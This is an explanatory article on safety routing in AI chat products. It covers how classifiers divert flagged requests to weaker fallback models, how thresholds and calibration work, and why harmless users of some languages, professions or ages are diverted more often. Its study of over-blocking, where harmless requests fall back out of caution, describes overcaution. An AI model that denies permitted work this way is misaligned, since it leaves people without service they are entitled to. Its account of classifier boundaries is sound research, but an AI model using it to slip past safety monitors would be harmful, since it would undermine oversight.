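# Who gets the more cautious AI model when safety routing acts on uncertainty

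## What safety routing is and what it is uncertain about

Safety routing is the practice of sending a user's request to a different AI model because an automated check judged that the request or the user might pose or face a risk. Companies that run large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, usually offer several models that differ in ability, speed and price, and the user picks one. If the check flags a possible risk, a more cautious model answers instead of the one the user picked. This replacement is called a fallback, and the weaker or more restricted model that takes over is called the fallback model.

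OpenAI began testing a safety router in ChatGPT in September 2025. Anthropic, the maker of Claude, built fallbacks into its strongest public model in June 2026. Anthropic presented the fallback as a far better experience than an outright refusal. The user still gets an answer, though from a model that is less useful to an attacker. No check can determine a user's intentions from a few lines of text, so a provider that wants to stop nearly every dangerous request will also divert requests from people who mean no harm. Whether speakers of some languages, or members of some professions or age groups, lose their chosen model more often depends on what the check measures and what happens when its result is unclear.

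### The path of one request

Suppose a pharmacology student picks Claude Fable 5, the model Anthropic released in June 2026, and asks how research on snake venom led to captopril, a drug for high blood pressure. The question is harmless, but it concerns a toxin, and toxicology is one of the subjects Anthropic's safeguards cover.

The request goes to a safety classifier, a separate and usually smaller AI system that scores how likely a request or an answer is to be harmful. According to Anthropic's help page *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5*, the classifiers run on every request and check everything the model reads, including stored memory, attached files and web search results. A document the student attached but never read closely can therefore trigger a fallback. Classifiers also check the answer as the model writes it, so a fallback can happen partway through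 a reply.

Many classifiers are language models themselves, with instructions to label a conversation "safe" or "unsafe". Such a model gives each of the two words a raw value, z. Liu, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation*, set out the usual conversion into a probability:

p(unsafe) = e^z(unsafe) / (e^z(unsafe) + e^z(safe))

If the raw value for "unsafe" is two points higher than the value for "safe", the score is about 0.88. Openly published classifiers work this way. Anthropic describes its own classifiers in terms of a boundary between allowed and blocked content, which it shapes with written rules and training examples.

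The system then compares the score with a threshold. If the score is below it, Fable 5 answers and the student notices nothing. If the score is above it, the classifier triggers a fallback, and the system runs the same question again on Opus 5. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains that Opus 5 lacks Fable 5's level of biological capability and so offers less to a malicious user. The student sees a notice, the reply is labeled with the name of the model that wrote it, and the conversation stays on Opus until the student switches back. If the user has turned off automatic switching, the conversation pauses instead. The arrangement was still in place in November 2026, when *Claude Fable 5.2*, Anthropic's product page for the newest version, listed Opus 5 as the fallback model for biology and Opus 4.8 for cybersecurity.

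According to Anthropic's technical guide, *Introducing Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5*, software developers who build on the model receive a refusal and the name of the classifier responsible when a request is blocked. A second model answers only if the developer has set one up. Fallback models have classifiers too, so a request does not always stop at the first fallback. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5* describes fallbacks from Opus 5.5 to Opus 5 for dual-use biology (knowledge that serves both legitimate work and serious harm) and from either model to Opus 4.8 for riskier cybersecurity requests. Attempts to extract a model's private reasoning are blocked without a fallback.

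### Errors, thresholds and calibration

A false positive is a harmless request that triggers a fallback, and a miss is a harmful request that doesn't. A group's false-positive rate is the share of its harmless requests that trigger a fallback, and its miss rate is the share of its harmful requests that don't.

Most fallbacks can be mistakes even when the classifier's false-positive rate is low, because harmless requests far outnumber harmful ones. Suppose a service receives 100,000 requests a day, 100 of them harmful, and its classifier has a false-positive rate of 1% and a miss rate of 10%. The classifier would catch 90 harmful requests and divert 999 harmless ones, so about 92% of the fallbacks would be mistakes.

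Lowering the threshold reduces misses but adds false positives. In the *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), the safety documentation for a programming model, OpenAI states that it prioritized catching dangerous interactions over leaving low-risk ones alone. A fast classifier first picks out content about cybersecurity, and OpenAI set its threshold to catch at least 90% of such content. A slower reasoning model then sorts that content, and OpenAI uses the results, among other things, to route some high-risk traffic to less capable models. On a test set of deliberately difficult cases, the slower model caught 77.8% of the user prompts it should have caught, but only 37.1% of the prompts it flagged belonged in the guarded categories. These figures would be different for ordinary traffic.

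Calibration is a separate property. A classifier is well calibrated if its stated probabilities match actual frequencies, so that one in ten requests scored 10% is harmful. The usual measure, expected calibration error, groups predictions by confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy across groups, weighted by group size, so a perfect score is zero. When Liu and colleagues tested nine open classifiers on twelve benchmarks in 2024, the lowest average error on user prompts was 14.4%, and several classifiers made most of their predictions with more than 90% confidence. Among newer classifiers, *Safety Reconstructed* (Lek, Mălan and colleagues, 2026) reports an error of 8.75% for its own design and 13.84% for Qwen3Guard, a widely used alternative.

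Poor calibration matters because a system can act on uncertainty only if its scores reflect it. *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* (2026) examined a classifier that reasons in words before giving its verdict, and found that 99.8% of its scores were pinned at zero or one. That leaves almost no intermediate scores where a threshold could be set. With false positives held to 1%, the classifier kept only about a tenth of its ability to catch harmful content. When it flags a harmless request, the score alone makes the case look certain.

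### Doubt about the request, the person or the answer

A router cannot always determine whether a request is dangerous. Anthropic's biology classifier has this problem with a question about growing a pathogen, because a vaccine developer and a weapon builder might ask it in the same words.

The uncertainty can be about who the user is. OpenAI's age prediction system estimates whether a user is under 18, using signals such as how old the account is and when it is usually active.

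A router can also be unsure whether a small model's answer is right. In an experiment in *Who Pays for Efficient Inference?* (Hossen, Rahman and colleagues, 2026), a small model answered multiple-choice questions, and a question went to a larger model when the small model's top two options had nearly equal scores.

Each of these doubts needs different evidence. An identity document resolves doubt about a user's age, but only something like a second opinion from a better model helps establish whether an answer is correct. Doubts about danger and identity are harder to separate. When a provider cannot tell from the text of a request whether the user is a defender or an attacker, it may lift some restrictions for some users through trusted access programmes, which check who they are and what they work on. Doubt about the request then becomes doubt about the person, and it remains for anyone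 who cannot produce the right credentials.

### The reversal between cost routing and safety routing

The multiple-choice experiment is an example of cost routing, which chooses between a small and a large model to save money. The survey *Dynamic Model Routing and Cascading for Efficient LLM Inference* (Moslem and Kelleher, 2026) distinguishes two designs. A router in the strict sense chooses one model from the pool based on the request. A cascade tries a small model first and, if the answer looks inadequate, passes the request to a larger one, a step called escalation.

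Hossen and colleagues simulated a cascade. For each question, they subtracted the probability of the small model's second choice from that of its first. They then escalated questions to a larger model, starting with the smallest margins, until they had used up a fixed budget. In every comparison, the larger model outscored the smaller one from the same family, by 8.5 to 32.6 percentage points depending on the task and family. A larger model occasionally got a question wrong that the small one had got right, but on average users stood to gain from escalation when the small model was uncertain.

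In safety routing the same kind of doubt moves the user the other way, to the more restricted model. The reason is the cost of each mistake. Suppose a needless fallback costs F, a miss costs M, and correct decisions cost nothing. If a request has probability p of being harmful, letting it through costs p × M on average and diverting it costs (1 − p) × F. Diverting is the cheaper course whenever

p > F / (F + M)

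If a miss is a thousand times as bad as a needless fallback, the threshold is about 0.1%. About 999 in 1,000 requests that score just above the threshold are harmless, but the rule diverts them all. This calculation comes from textbook decision theory, not any provider's published formula, and it assumes the scores are well calibrated. But it shows why a provider worried about a catastrophe can divert many requests it believes are harmless without making an error by its own standards.

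Mistakes in the two kinds of routing also affect different people. An unnecessary escalation wastes the provider's computing power, and the provider bears that expense at least until it passes it on in its prices. An unnecessary fallback affects the user, who gets an answer from a model they did not choose. If a system is less certain about questions in Bangla than in English, a cost router will tend to give Bangla speakers the large model more often, while a safety router could give them the restricted one more often.

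A system can respond to doubt with further review instead of a more restricted answer. *UniGuard* (2026) relies on its classifier alone only when the classifier's confidence exceeds a threshold, and otherwise sends the request to a human or a stronger model for review. The stronger model only reviews the request, so the user's chosen model can still answer if the request is cleared. OpenAI adopted a similar approach for GPT-5.6. A flagged request waits for an additional automated check, and the user can either wait or retry with a faster, less capable model. This mostly just delays the answer, but after a run of requests that look risky, the check may temporarily apply to everything the account sends, on any subject.

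### How far real products act on uncertainty

OpenAI's age prediction is uncertainty-triggered. OpenAI's *Building towards age prediction* (2025) announced that when the company wasn't confident about someone's age or had incomplete information, it would "default to the under-18 experience", even if nothing suggested the user was a child. OpenAI's *Our approach to age prediction* (2026) restated the rule when the system rolled out. OpenAI describes the result as extra protections on the account rather than a change of model, so it is closely related to a fallback but not strictly one.

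Anthropic's classifiers fit this pattern less neatly because no separate measure of uncertainty triggers the fallback. Instead, Anthropic allowed for uncertainty when it set the boundary for blocking requests. *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes a safety margin of requests that Anthropic considers very likely benign but blocks on purpose because it cannot be sure. To pass, a request "has to look very clearly safe". The margin protects against weaknesses in the classifier as well as ambiguity in requests. Someone who finds a trick for getting slightly past the boundary should still reach only harmless material.

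Some harmless requests fall back even when the classifier is certain. Anthropic treats dual-use virology as a guarded subject, so a classifier that recognises a vaccine researcher's question as virology and blocks it is working as intended. Anthropic defines a false positive as a classifier firing on content outside the guarded scope, so this fallback doesn't count as one, although it is an error if judged by whether the request was harmless. A provider's published false-positive figures can therefore understate how often people who work in a guarded field have harmless requests blocked.

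A developer may decide to safeguard a subject because it is unsure what its model can do. OpenAI had no definitive evidence that GPT-5.3-Codex had reached the relevant level of cybersecurity capability, but it could not rule this out, so it applied its strictest cybersecurity safeguards to date.

A more cautious model is also not necessarily a less capable one. OpenAI's *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* (2025) announced that conversations showing signs of acute distress would go to a reasoning model, which works through a problem at length before replying, whichever model the user had selected. A weaker model reduces the danger in biology and cybersecurity, where a capable one could help an attacker. When a person is in distress, the danger is a careless reply, and OpenAI's tests had found that reasoning models follow safety guidelines more consistently. In a statement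 that Willison (2025) reproduced, Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, compared the switch to the way ChatGPT then sent harder questions to its reasoning models. The comparison is now out of date, at least for Plus and Pro subscribers, because according to OpenAI, ChatGPT's fast "Instant" setting no longer automatically moves their complex requests to a higher level of thinking.

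## How one threshold gives groups different fallback rates

A router can apply the same threshold to every user, without considering language, profession or age, and still divert one group's harmless requests several times as often as another's. This happens when the two groups' harmless requests tend to receive different scores. The size of the gap in diversion rates depends on where the provider sets the threshold.

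### Where the threshold comes from

Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, derived the probability threshold F / (F + M), where F is the harm from a needless fallback and M the harm from a miss. If a miss is 99 times as harmful as a needless fallback, the threshold is 1%. Elkan's example is a bank that refuses a large card payment even though it is probably legitimate.

The bank's threshold also falls as the payment grows. Elkan assumes that refusing a legitimate payment costs the bank $20, refusing a fraudulent one gains it $20, approving a fraudulent one loses the full amount, and approving a legitimate one earns 2% of the amount. With these figures, the bank should refuse a $100 payment once the probability of fraud passes about 15%, and a $1,000 payment once it passes about 4%. By the same logic, a provider that fears biological weapons more than other misuse will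 set a lower threshold for biology. Biologists will then lose their chosen model at scores that wouldn't trigger a fallback in another subject.

The quality of the fallback model also affects F. If the replacement is nearly as good as the original, a needless fallback does less harm, so the formula gives a lower threshold. Halving F in the example above lowers the threshold from 1% to about 0.5%. A better fallback model can therefore lead to more fallbacks, though each one harms the user less.

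The formula is reliable only if the scores are accurate probabilities. *Thresholding for Making Classifiers Cost-sensitive* (Sheng and Ling, 2006) compared the formula's threshold with one found by trying out values on training data. The threshold found by searching gave a lower total penalty for errors on nine of twelve datasets and the same penalty on one. But the search minimises the total penalty over all the data, and a group that supplies 1% of the traffic contributes little to that total, so the threshold that is best overall can be poor for that group.

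### Two invented groups

Differences between groups are easiest to see in log-odds, ln(p / (1 − p)), which spread out the small probabilities where safety thresholds lie. If a classifier labels text "safe" or "unsafe", the log-odds of "unsafe" are its raw output for "unsafe" minus its raw output for "safe". A probability of 1% has log-odds of −4.6, and 10% has −2.2.

In this invented example, the log-odds for each group's harmless requests follow a normal distribution, or bell curve. Group A has a mean of −8 and a standard deviation of 1.5, while group B has a mean of −7.5 and a standard deviation of 2. A typical harmless request scores about 0.03% in group A and 0.06% in group B, so the classifier rates both as very safe. Each group's false-positive rate is the share of its curve that lies above the threshold.

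| Threshold | Cost of a miss relative to a needless fallback | Group A | Group B | Gap | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9 times | 0.005% | 0.4% | 0.4 points | 73 |
| 1% | 99 times | 1.2% | 7.3% | 6.2 points | 6.3 |
| 0.1% | 999 times | 23% | 38% | 15 points | 1.6 |

A wider safety margin means a lower threshold. Lowering the threshold from 10% to 1% increases the gap between the groups' fallback rates from 0.4 to 6.2 percentage points but reduces their ratio from 73 to about 6. Out of 100,000 harmless requests from each group, the number of extra fallbacks in group B rises from about 400 to about 6,200, even though the groups look more alike when compared by ratio. The ratio falls because a high threshold catches only the far tail of each curve, where nearly all the requests come from group B, while a lower one also catches many requests from group A.

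The gap eventually closes again as the threshold falls. In this example it peaks at about 15 percentage points near a threshold of 0.1%, and at 0.01% both groups are switched away from their chosen model on about four-fifths of their harmless requests. Anthropic came close to this extreme in biology when it launched Fable 5 with classifiers that blocked almost all queries on the subject. People with biology questions must have been affected about equally, so the inequality was between them and people asking about other subjects.

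Sahoo, Puhan and Mahanta (2026), in *The Margin Knows the Background*, measured the same pattern in image classifiers that decline to answer when they are unsure. Their groups were types of photograph, such as waterbirds against a land background, rather than people. At the most lenient of three settings, one classifier left 9% of all images unanswered, but 16% in the worst-affected group. At the strictest setting, it left 30% and 48% unanswered. The gap between the two rates grew from 6.8 to 17.9 percentage points, while their ratio fell from about 1.75 to 1.6.

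Sahoo and colleagues also proved that groups have equal rates at every threshold only if the score is statistically independent of group membership. For safety routing, harmless requests would therefore need the same distribution of scores in every group. Even a weak dependence can produce a large gap in fallbacks. In the invented example, a random harmless request from group B outscores a random one from group A only 58% of the time, yet group B has six times as many fallbacks at a threshold of 1%.

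Adding random noise to a classifier's scores brings groups' rates closer together, so equal rates alone don't show that the classifier is good. Sahoo and colleagues therefore tested whether changing the score did better than adding noise. On the bird photographs, replacing the usual confidence score cut the gaps from 13–22 points to 4–6 points and did better than noise, although overall errors rose slightly. On a second dataset, the replacement raised errors much more, and for one of the three models it did no better than noise.

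### Harmless requests that resemble harmful ones

A group's average score rises when its harmless requests resemble harmful ones. If group B differed from group A only in its average score, its false-positive rate at the 1% threshold would be 2.6%, a little over twice group A's.

*Jev as an LLM Safety Guardrail* (2026) tested a classifier called Jev on XSTest, a collection of prompts that includes harmless questions with alarming wording, such as how to kill a computer process. The harmless prompts scored 0.14 on average, which is 14 times the 1% threshold. A few very high scores can pull up an average, so we can't tell from this how many of the prompts scored above 1%. The harmful prompts averaged 0.87, and by one common measure a threshold of 0.60 separated the two groups best. A provider that sets its threshold near 1% because it fears a catastrophe therefore has a much bigger problem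 with harmless prompts that sound alarming than one that sets it at 0.60.

A harmless request can resemble a harmful one in topic, vocabulary or form and differ only in intent. Virologists and security engineers are likely to send many such requests. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026), which describes an open multilingual classifier, uses a set of them in training, along with a separate set of harmless everyday requests. False positives also occur on prompts unrelated to any dangerous subject. *GLiGuard* (2026) reports that its classifier occasionally flagged prompts about family gatherings or romantic interest, because it treated mentions of a sensitive subject as endorsements of harm. The paper attributes many of the classifier's other apparent false positives to debatable labels in the test data.

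Anthropic warns that sophisticated actors make dangerous tasks look like ordinary research. If many attackers pose as vaccine researchers, a larger share of requests that sound like vaccine research will be harmful. Even a perfectly calibrated classifier will then give honest vaccine researchers' requests higher scores.

Corbett-Davies and Goel (2018), in *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness*, show that accurate risk scores produce different error rates under a single threshold whenever the true distribution of risk differs between groups. Statisticians call this infra-marginality. A difference in false-positive rates therefore doesn't prove that a classifier is faulty. Making the error rates equal often means treating some low-risk members of one group as high-risk, or some high-risk members of another as low-risk, which is one way definitions of fairness conflict.

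### Thin training data

When a classifier has seen few examples of a group's language or subject matter, its scores become more erratic, which widens the group's curve. If group B had group A's mean but kept its own wider spread, its false-positive rate at the 1% threshold would be 4.4%, compared with 1.2% for group A. Spread matters most when the threshold is far above a typical score. At the 10% threshold, the wider spread alone would raise the rate from 0.005% to 0.19%, while the higher mean alone would raise it only to 0.02%.

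Random scoring errors increase fallbacks even if they average out to zero. An error that lowers a harmless request's score usually changes nothing, because the request would have passed anyway, but one that raises the score can push it over the threshold.

Suppose a developer has 20 examples of one kind of request, all harmless. At 95% confidence, the true share of harmful requests of that kind could still be as high as 14%. Bringing that limit below 1% takes about 300 examples, all harmless. Real classifiers also learn from similar requests, so 300 isn't a literal requirement. But when a request has to look very clearly safe to pass, as Anthropic says of Fable 5's safeguards, common kinds of request will meet the standard sooner than rare ones.

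*Towards Provably Fair Machine Learning* (2026) makes a similar point about systems that decline to predict when their confidence is low. These systems abstain more often for small subgroups, because little data leaves a wide range of plausible probabilities. The paper's method adds evidence from the broader groups to which a subgroup belongs, and abstains only when the evidence rules out every consistent prediction.

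*Unequal Uncertainty* (Sargeant, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) describes how this could happen in consumer credit. Past discrimination in lending can leave some applicants with incomplete or noisy credit histories. A lending model is then less certain about them, so a rule that refers uncertain cases to a loan officer refers these applicants more often, even though the rule doesn't mention any group. The lending model is hypothetical, but the argument draws on research into uneven uncertainty in credit scoring.

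The evidence for AI models and languages is less direct. *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?* (Zhang, Patel and colleagues, 2026) found more borderline prompts and less consistent responses in low-resource languages, but it measured how chatbots responded to harmful prompts, not how classifiers scored harmless ones.

Good calibration overall can hide errors within a group, as Sargeant and colleagues stress. Suppose 2% of all requests scored at 2% are harmful, so the classifier looks perfectly calibrated. If 95% of those requests come from group A and 2.1% of them are harmful, the rate among the rest, from group B, is about 0.1%. The classifier overstates the risk of these group B requests twentyfold, and a 1% threshold diverts all of them.

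### A classifier with no information

A calibrated classifier that has no useful information about a request can only return the base rate, the overall share of harmful requests. Suppose the base rate is 2%. The classifier scores every request at 2%, which is perfectly calibrated because 2% of them are harmful. With a threshold of 1%, it diverts every request, so the false-positive rate is 100%. If the base rate is 0.5%, the same threshold diverts none and misses every harmful request. A small change in the base rate or the threshold can therefore switch a whole group between having all its requests diverted and having none diverted.

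With little information about a group, an overconfident classifier thus gives its members widely scattered scores, while a well-calibrated one gives them scores close to the base rate. In the second case, the group avoids fallbacks while the threshold is above the base rate, but almost all of its members lose their chosen model at once when the threshold drops below it. OpenAI defaults to the restricted experience when a user's age is uncertain, so people about whom its system has little information get that experience.

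Corbett-Davies and Goel find the same problem in redlining, the illegal practice of denying loans based on where people live. A bank that scores applicants by neighbourhood alone, ignoring income and credit history, can have well-calibrated scores and still refuse creditworthy people in high-risk neighbourhoods. Designers can cause this without intending to discriminate if they leave out important information. Similarly, a router that detects a virology request but has no evidence of the user's purpose assigns every virologist the average risk of the subject.

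The base rate built into a classifier may also differ from the one in real traffic. Elkan considers it reasonable to train on equal numbers of positive and negative examples when the real base rate is unknown, and gives a formula for correcting the scores later. Suppose half the training examples are harmful but only one in 1,000 real requests is. A request that gives the classifier no evidence either way would score 50%, although its real probability of being harmful is 0.1%. Every such request would exceed a 1% threshold unless the scores were corrected. Even a score of 90% would correspond to a real probability of only about 0.9%, which is still below the threshold.

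### Selective classification and unequal accuracy

In selective classification, a model answers only when it is confident enough and otherwise abstains. *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups* (Jones, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020) tested this on five datasets. Abstaining raised average accuracy on all of them, but it helped the least accurate group much less and sometimes lowered that group's accuracy.

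Each dataset contains a cue that predicts the correct label for most examples but not for a minority. In the chest X-rays, for instance, most patients with fluid around the lung also have a support device, such as a tube that drains the fluid. A model can learn to rely on the device and miss patients who have fluid but no device, and who may not have been treated.

| Dataset | Task | Misleading cue | Smallest group in the training data | Accuracy of the worst group as the model abstains more |
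|---|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA | Identify hair colour in photos | Gender | Blond men: 1,387 of 162,770 | Falls |
| CivilComments | Detect toxic comments | Mention of Christianity | Toxic comments that mention it: 2,446 of 269,038 | Mixed |
| Waterbirds | Tell waterbirds from landbirds | Water or land background | Waterbirds on land: 56 of 4,795 | Mixed |
| CheXpert-device | Detect fluid around the lung | Support device | Fluid without a device: 5,467 of 112,100 | Mixed |
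| MultiNLI | Judge whether one sentence follows from another | Words such as "no" and "never" | Sentence follows despite such a word: 1,521 of 206,175 | Rises slowly |

On MultiNLI, when the model answered only half of the examples, accuracy rose from 65% to 75% in the worst group and from 77% to 95% in the next-worst group. The gap between the two groups grew from 12 to 20 points.

Jones and colleagues examined the distribution of margins to explain these results. An example's margin is the model's confidence if its answer is right, and the negative of that confidence if its answer is wrong. If the model abstains whenever its confidence is below some value τ, it drops all examples with margins between −τ and τ. Its accuracy on the remaining examples depends on how many right answers have margins above τ and how many wrong ones have margins below −τ.

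If a group's margins are mostly negative, abstaining can remove a larger share of its right answers than of its wrong ones. For an invented group whose margins are normally distributed with a mean of −0.5 and a standard deviation of 1, the model gets 31% of its answers right if it answers everything, but only 18% if it abstains below a confidence of 1. Jones and colleagues proved that for a broad family of symmetric distributions, including the normal, accuracy that starts at 50% or more rises steadily with more abstention, and accuracy that starts lower falls steadily. This fits CelebA, where accuracy for the worst group started below 50% and fell.

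They also compared each model with a hypothetical group-agnostic reference, which gives the same number of right and wrong answers at each threshold but abstains without regard to group. The reference has the same average accuracy as the real model, but the real models were substantially less accurate in the worst group. A second way of estimating confidence gave similar results.

Sahoo and colleagues repeated the comparison in 2026 with newer image models. With the usual confidence score, the worst group's error rate was clearly above the reference in five of six tests on Waterbirds, but in none on a second dataset of objects in six kinds of surroundings. So selective classification doesn't always magnify disparities, and the risk seems greatest where a model relies on a misleading cue.

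Jones and colleagues tested a remedy that makes accuracy more equal across groups before the models abstain at all. Ordinary training minimises the average error, but they used group distributionally robust optimisation (group DRO), which minimises the error of whichever group is doing worst. Accuracy became much more equal across groups. Accuracy in the worst group then rose consistently as the models abstained more, at a rate comparable to the reference, with small shortfalls on Waterbirds and CheXpert-device. Group DRO requires a group label for every training example, and such labels are not always available.

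### What carries over to safety routing

A threshold can improve a system's overall performance while performance for a minority group barely improves or gets worse, and nobody will notice unless they measure each group separately. *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (2025) also warns of this, and adds that institutions might use uncertainty as a pretext for turning away people they prefer not to serve.

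The accuracy results do not transfer so easily to safety routing, because Jones and colleagues studied errors among the questions a model answered. In safety routing, the fallback itself burdens a harmless user, and reducing errors can increase fallbacks. Jones and colleagues showed that, for the worst group to do at least as well as the reference at every threshold, the model must abstain on that group more often when the threshold is low. If the group has three times the error rate of the others, the model must at first abstain on it at least three times as often. That may be acceptable when a human expert handles the abstentions, but it would triple the number of fallbacks for users who wanted the stronger model. They left the burden of abstention, and the fairness of unequal abstention rates, to future work.

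The thresholds also work differently. In selective classification, a model abstains when neither answer is clearly better. Sargeant and colleagues measure this uncertainty with entropy, which for a two-way choice is highest, at 1 bit, when the probability is 50%. A request with a 1% probability of harm has an entropy of only 0.08 bits, so most systems that act on entropy would not abstain, but a safety router with a threshold just under 1% would divert it. The router would also divert a harmless request that the classifier wrongly scored at 99%, whereas a selective classifier would answer.

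Equal accuracy would therefore not guarantee equal fallback rates. In the invented example, a threshold of 50% would classify more than 99.99% of harmless requests correctly in both groups, but a threshold of 1% gives group B six times as many fallbacks. Group DRO could still help, because Jones and colleagues found that it made the groups' whole margin distributions more similar, not just their accuracy. A developer using it for safety routing would have to check each group's false-positive rate at the threshold in use. Setting a separate threshold for each group would change those rates directly, but it has its own drawbacks.

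## Experiments on confidence and complexity routers across languages and dialects

The most direct tests of who gets the weaker model come from cost routing. Moslem and Kelleher warn that routers built to save money could quietly and unintentionally give worse answers to speakers of under-represented languages, people in specialised fields and people who write in non-standard styles. Two experiments from 2026 tested parts of this warning. In a comparison of four languages, English questions reached the stronger model least often on average. In a comparison of varieties of English, standard English questions reached it more often than questions in the other varieties. The results were opposite because the routers relied on different signals.

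### Confidence routing in four languages

Hossen and colleagues took a small model (1 to 1.7 billion parameters) and a larger one (3 to 4 billion) from each of three open model families, Qwen3, Gemma 3 and Llama 3.2. All six models answered the same multiple-choice questions in English, Bangla, Hindi and Urdu. The questions came from three benchmarks: Belebele for reading comprehension, MMLU-ProX-Lite for academic knowledge and reasoning, and SIB-200 for identifying a text's topic. The models made 42,288 predictions in total.

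The routing signal was the margin between the probabilities the small model gave its top two choices. Probabilities of 45% and 40% give a margin of 0.05, while 90% and 4% give a margin of 0.86. The router ranked the questions from all four languages together and escalated those with the smallest margins, up to a budget of half the questions. Escalation rates differed between languages even though the rule did not take language into account. Hossen and colleagues call the difference between the highest and lowest languages' rates the escalation gap.

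| Benchmark | Model family | English | Bangla | Hindi | Urdu | Escalation gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Belebele | Qwen3 | 28.3% | 55.3% | 58.7% | 57.7% | 30.3 |
| Belebele | Gemma 3 | 49.7% | 45.4% | 54.1% | 50.8% | 8.7 |
| Belebele | Llama 3.2 | 41.9% | 67.7% | 42.6% | 47.9% | 25.8 |
| MMLU-ProX-Lite | Qwen3 | 47.0% | 55.9% | 52.4% | 44.7% | 11.3 |
| MMLU-ProX-Lite | Gemma 3 | 48.3% | 48.6% | 50.2% | 52.9% | 4.6 |
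| MMLU-ProX-Lite | Llama 3.2 | 44.8% | 55.3% | 47.3% | 52.6% | 10.5 |
| SIB-200 | Qwen3 | 34.8% | 52.5% | 52.5% | 60.3% | 25.5 |
| SIB-200 | Gemma 3 | 52.0% | 48.5% | 49.0% | 50.5% | 3.4 |
| SIB-200 | Llama 3.2 | 49.0% | 48.0% | 51.0% | 52.0% | 3.9 |

The gaps ranged from 3.43 to 30.33 percentage points. The smallest may be noise, since it amounts to only seven of the 204 questions SIB-200 has per language.

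English had a mean escalation rate of 43.98% and the lowest rate in five of the nine settings, but it also had the highest rate in one. Bangla had the lowest rate in three settings and Urdu in one. The ranking varied because confidence depends on the model and the task as well as the language. The small Qwen3 model answered 72% of the English Belebele questions correctly but only 39% to 43% of those in the other languages, and its margins reflected some of that difference. The small Gemma 3 model was about ten points less accurate in Urdu than in Bangla on SIB-200, yet the router escalated the two languages at nearly the same rate.

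### Confident errors

Averaged over the nine settings, moving from the small model to the large one raised accuracy by 19 to 21 points in every language, including English. English questions were still escalated less often because the small models tended to have larger margins on them, including on some they answered incorrectly.

With Llama 3.2 on MMLU-ProX-Lite, the router escalated 44.8% of the English questions and 55.3% of the Bangla ones, although English stood to gain far more from the larger model. The small model did about equally badly in both languages, answering 14.0% of questions correctly in English and 14.4% in Bangla. The large model reached 32.8% in English but only 19.2% in Bangla.

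A confidence-based router can correct the small model's errors only when that model's confidence is low. If the small model is confidently wrong on a group's questions, the group keeps getting its wrong answers. Jones and colleagues found disproportionately many confident errors in the worst-served groups in their datasets, so the people who most need the stronger model may not get it.

Hossen and colleagues used the area under the curve (AUC) to measure how well low confidence identifies the errors that a larger model would fix. The AUC here is the probability that a randomly chosen fixable error has a smaller margin than a randomly chosen question of any other kind, so 0.5 is no better than chance. The average was 0.705 on SIB-200 and 0.612 on Belebele, but only 0.510 on MMLU-ProX-Lite.

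On that last benchmark, the small Llama model's error rate was 86% on the fifth of questions it was most confident about and 85% overall. With the same budget, a router that always chose the best questions to escalate would have reached 33% to 36% accuracy, while the confidence router reached 20% to 25%. The confidence router beat random selection with only one of the three families, by 1.14 points.

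Routing signals are often weak. Shihab, Al Ahsan and Swaqeeb (2026), in *Opportunity Is Not Realizability*, tested routers that choose among eight models before any has answered. The best router recovered only 7.5% to 14.4% of the accuracy gain that perfect choices would have achieved over the best single model. When a signal barely identifies who benefits, routing on it creates unequal access with little gain in accuracy.

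### Equal quotas and equal outcomes

Hossen and colleagues also tested equal-quota routing, which ranks questions within each language and escalates the same share of each, removing the escalation gap by construction. Overall accuracy barely changed. In seven of the nine settings, the difference from the pooled ranking was within statistical noise. In the other two, the pooled ranking was 0.69 points more accurate for Qwen3 on Belebele, and equal quotas were 0.38 points more accurate for Qwen3 on MMLU-ProX-Lite.

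The averages over the nine settings show how each language fared:

| Language | Small model alone | Escalation rate, pooled ranking | Accuracy, pooled ranking | Accuracy, equal quotas |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 49.0% | 44.0% | 61.1% | 62.5% |
| Bangla | 36.6% | 53.0% | 49.1% | 48.5% |
| Hindi | 39.7% | 50.9% | 51.9% | 51.6% |
| Urdu | 35.6% | 52.1% | 47.9% | 47.6% |

Compared with equal quotas, the pooled ranking lowered accuracy in English by 1.35 points and raised it in the other languages by 0.26 to 0.56 points. English still led the next language by about nine points. Equal quotas widened that lead slightly because they moved some escalations from languages with lower accuracy to English.

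Equal allocation therefore doesn't guarantee equal outcomes, and with some pairs of models no router can make outcomes equal. On Belebele, the small Qwen3 model was right more often in English (72%) than the large one was in Bangla, Hindi or Urdu (69% to 70%). Even if the router had sent every English question to the small model and every other question to the large one, accuracy would still have been higher in English. In this setting, escalations were also better targeted in English, with an AUC of 0.785 against 0.618 to 0.653 for the other languages, so an equal number of escalations was not equally useful across languages.

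### Larger models and more languages

Hossen and colleagues simulated their router using stored answers, and their models had at most 4 billion parameters. *Lost in Translation, Not in Confidence* (Du, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) tested 25 open models with 26 to 57 billion parameters in 14 languages. Developers fine-tune these models to return a probability for each possible decision, such as which tool to use, and other software acts directly on those probabilities.

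Every model was more accurate in English than in any other language. On average, accuracy was 3.5 points lower in the other languages, but confidence was only 1.8 points lower. Du and colleagues then set a confidence threshold for each model so that 95% of the answers it accepted in English were correct. About 15% of English requests and 20% of Tamil requests fell below the threshold, but only 90% of the accepted Tamil answers were correct. Reaching 95% in Tamil would have required rejecting 40% of requests. If the rejected requests went to a stronger model, Tamil speakers would get it more often than English speakers, but only half as often as they would need for equally reliable answers.

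All eight models built on Qwen3.8 lost between 13.6 and 17.8 points of accuracy in Tamil, while the other 17 lost between 2.9 and 5.7. One developer had a model in each group, and they lost 15.0 and 3.0 points respectively. A company could therefore change which users its router escalates by replacing the underlying model, even if it kept the same routing rule.

An audit that uses a language model to translate English prompts may also find a smaller gap between languages than users experience. When Du and colleagues gave the models the same questions in human translations and in translations by a language model, accuracy was higher on the language model's version in all 23 comparisons. For Tamil reading comprehension, the deficit against English was 15.3 points with the human translation and 6.2 points with the language model's.

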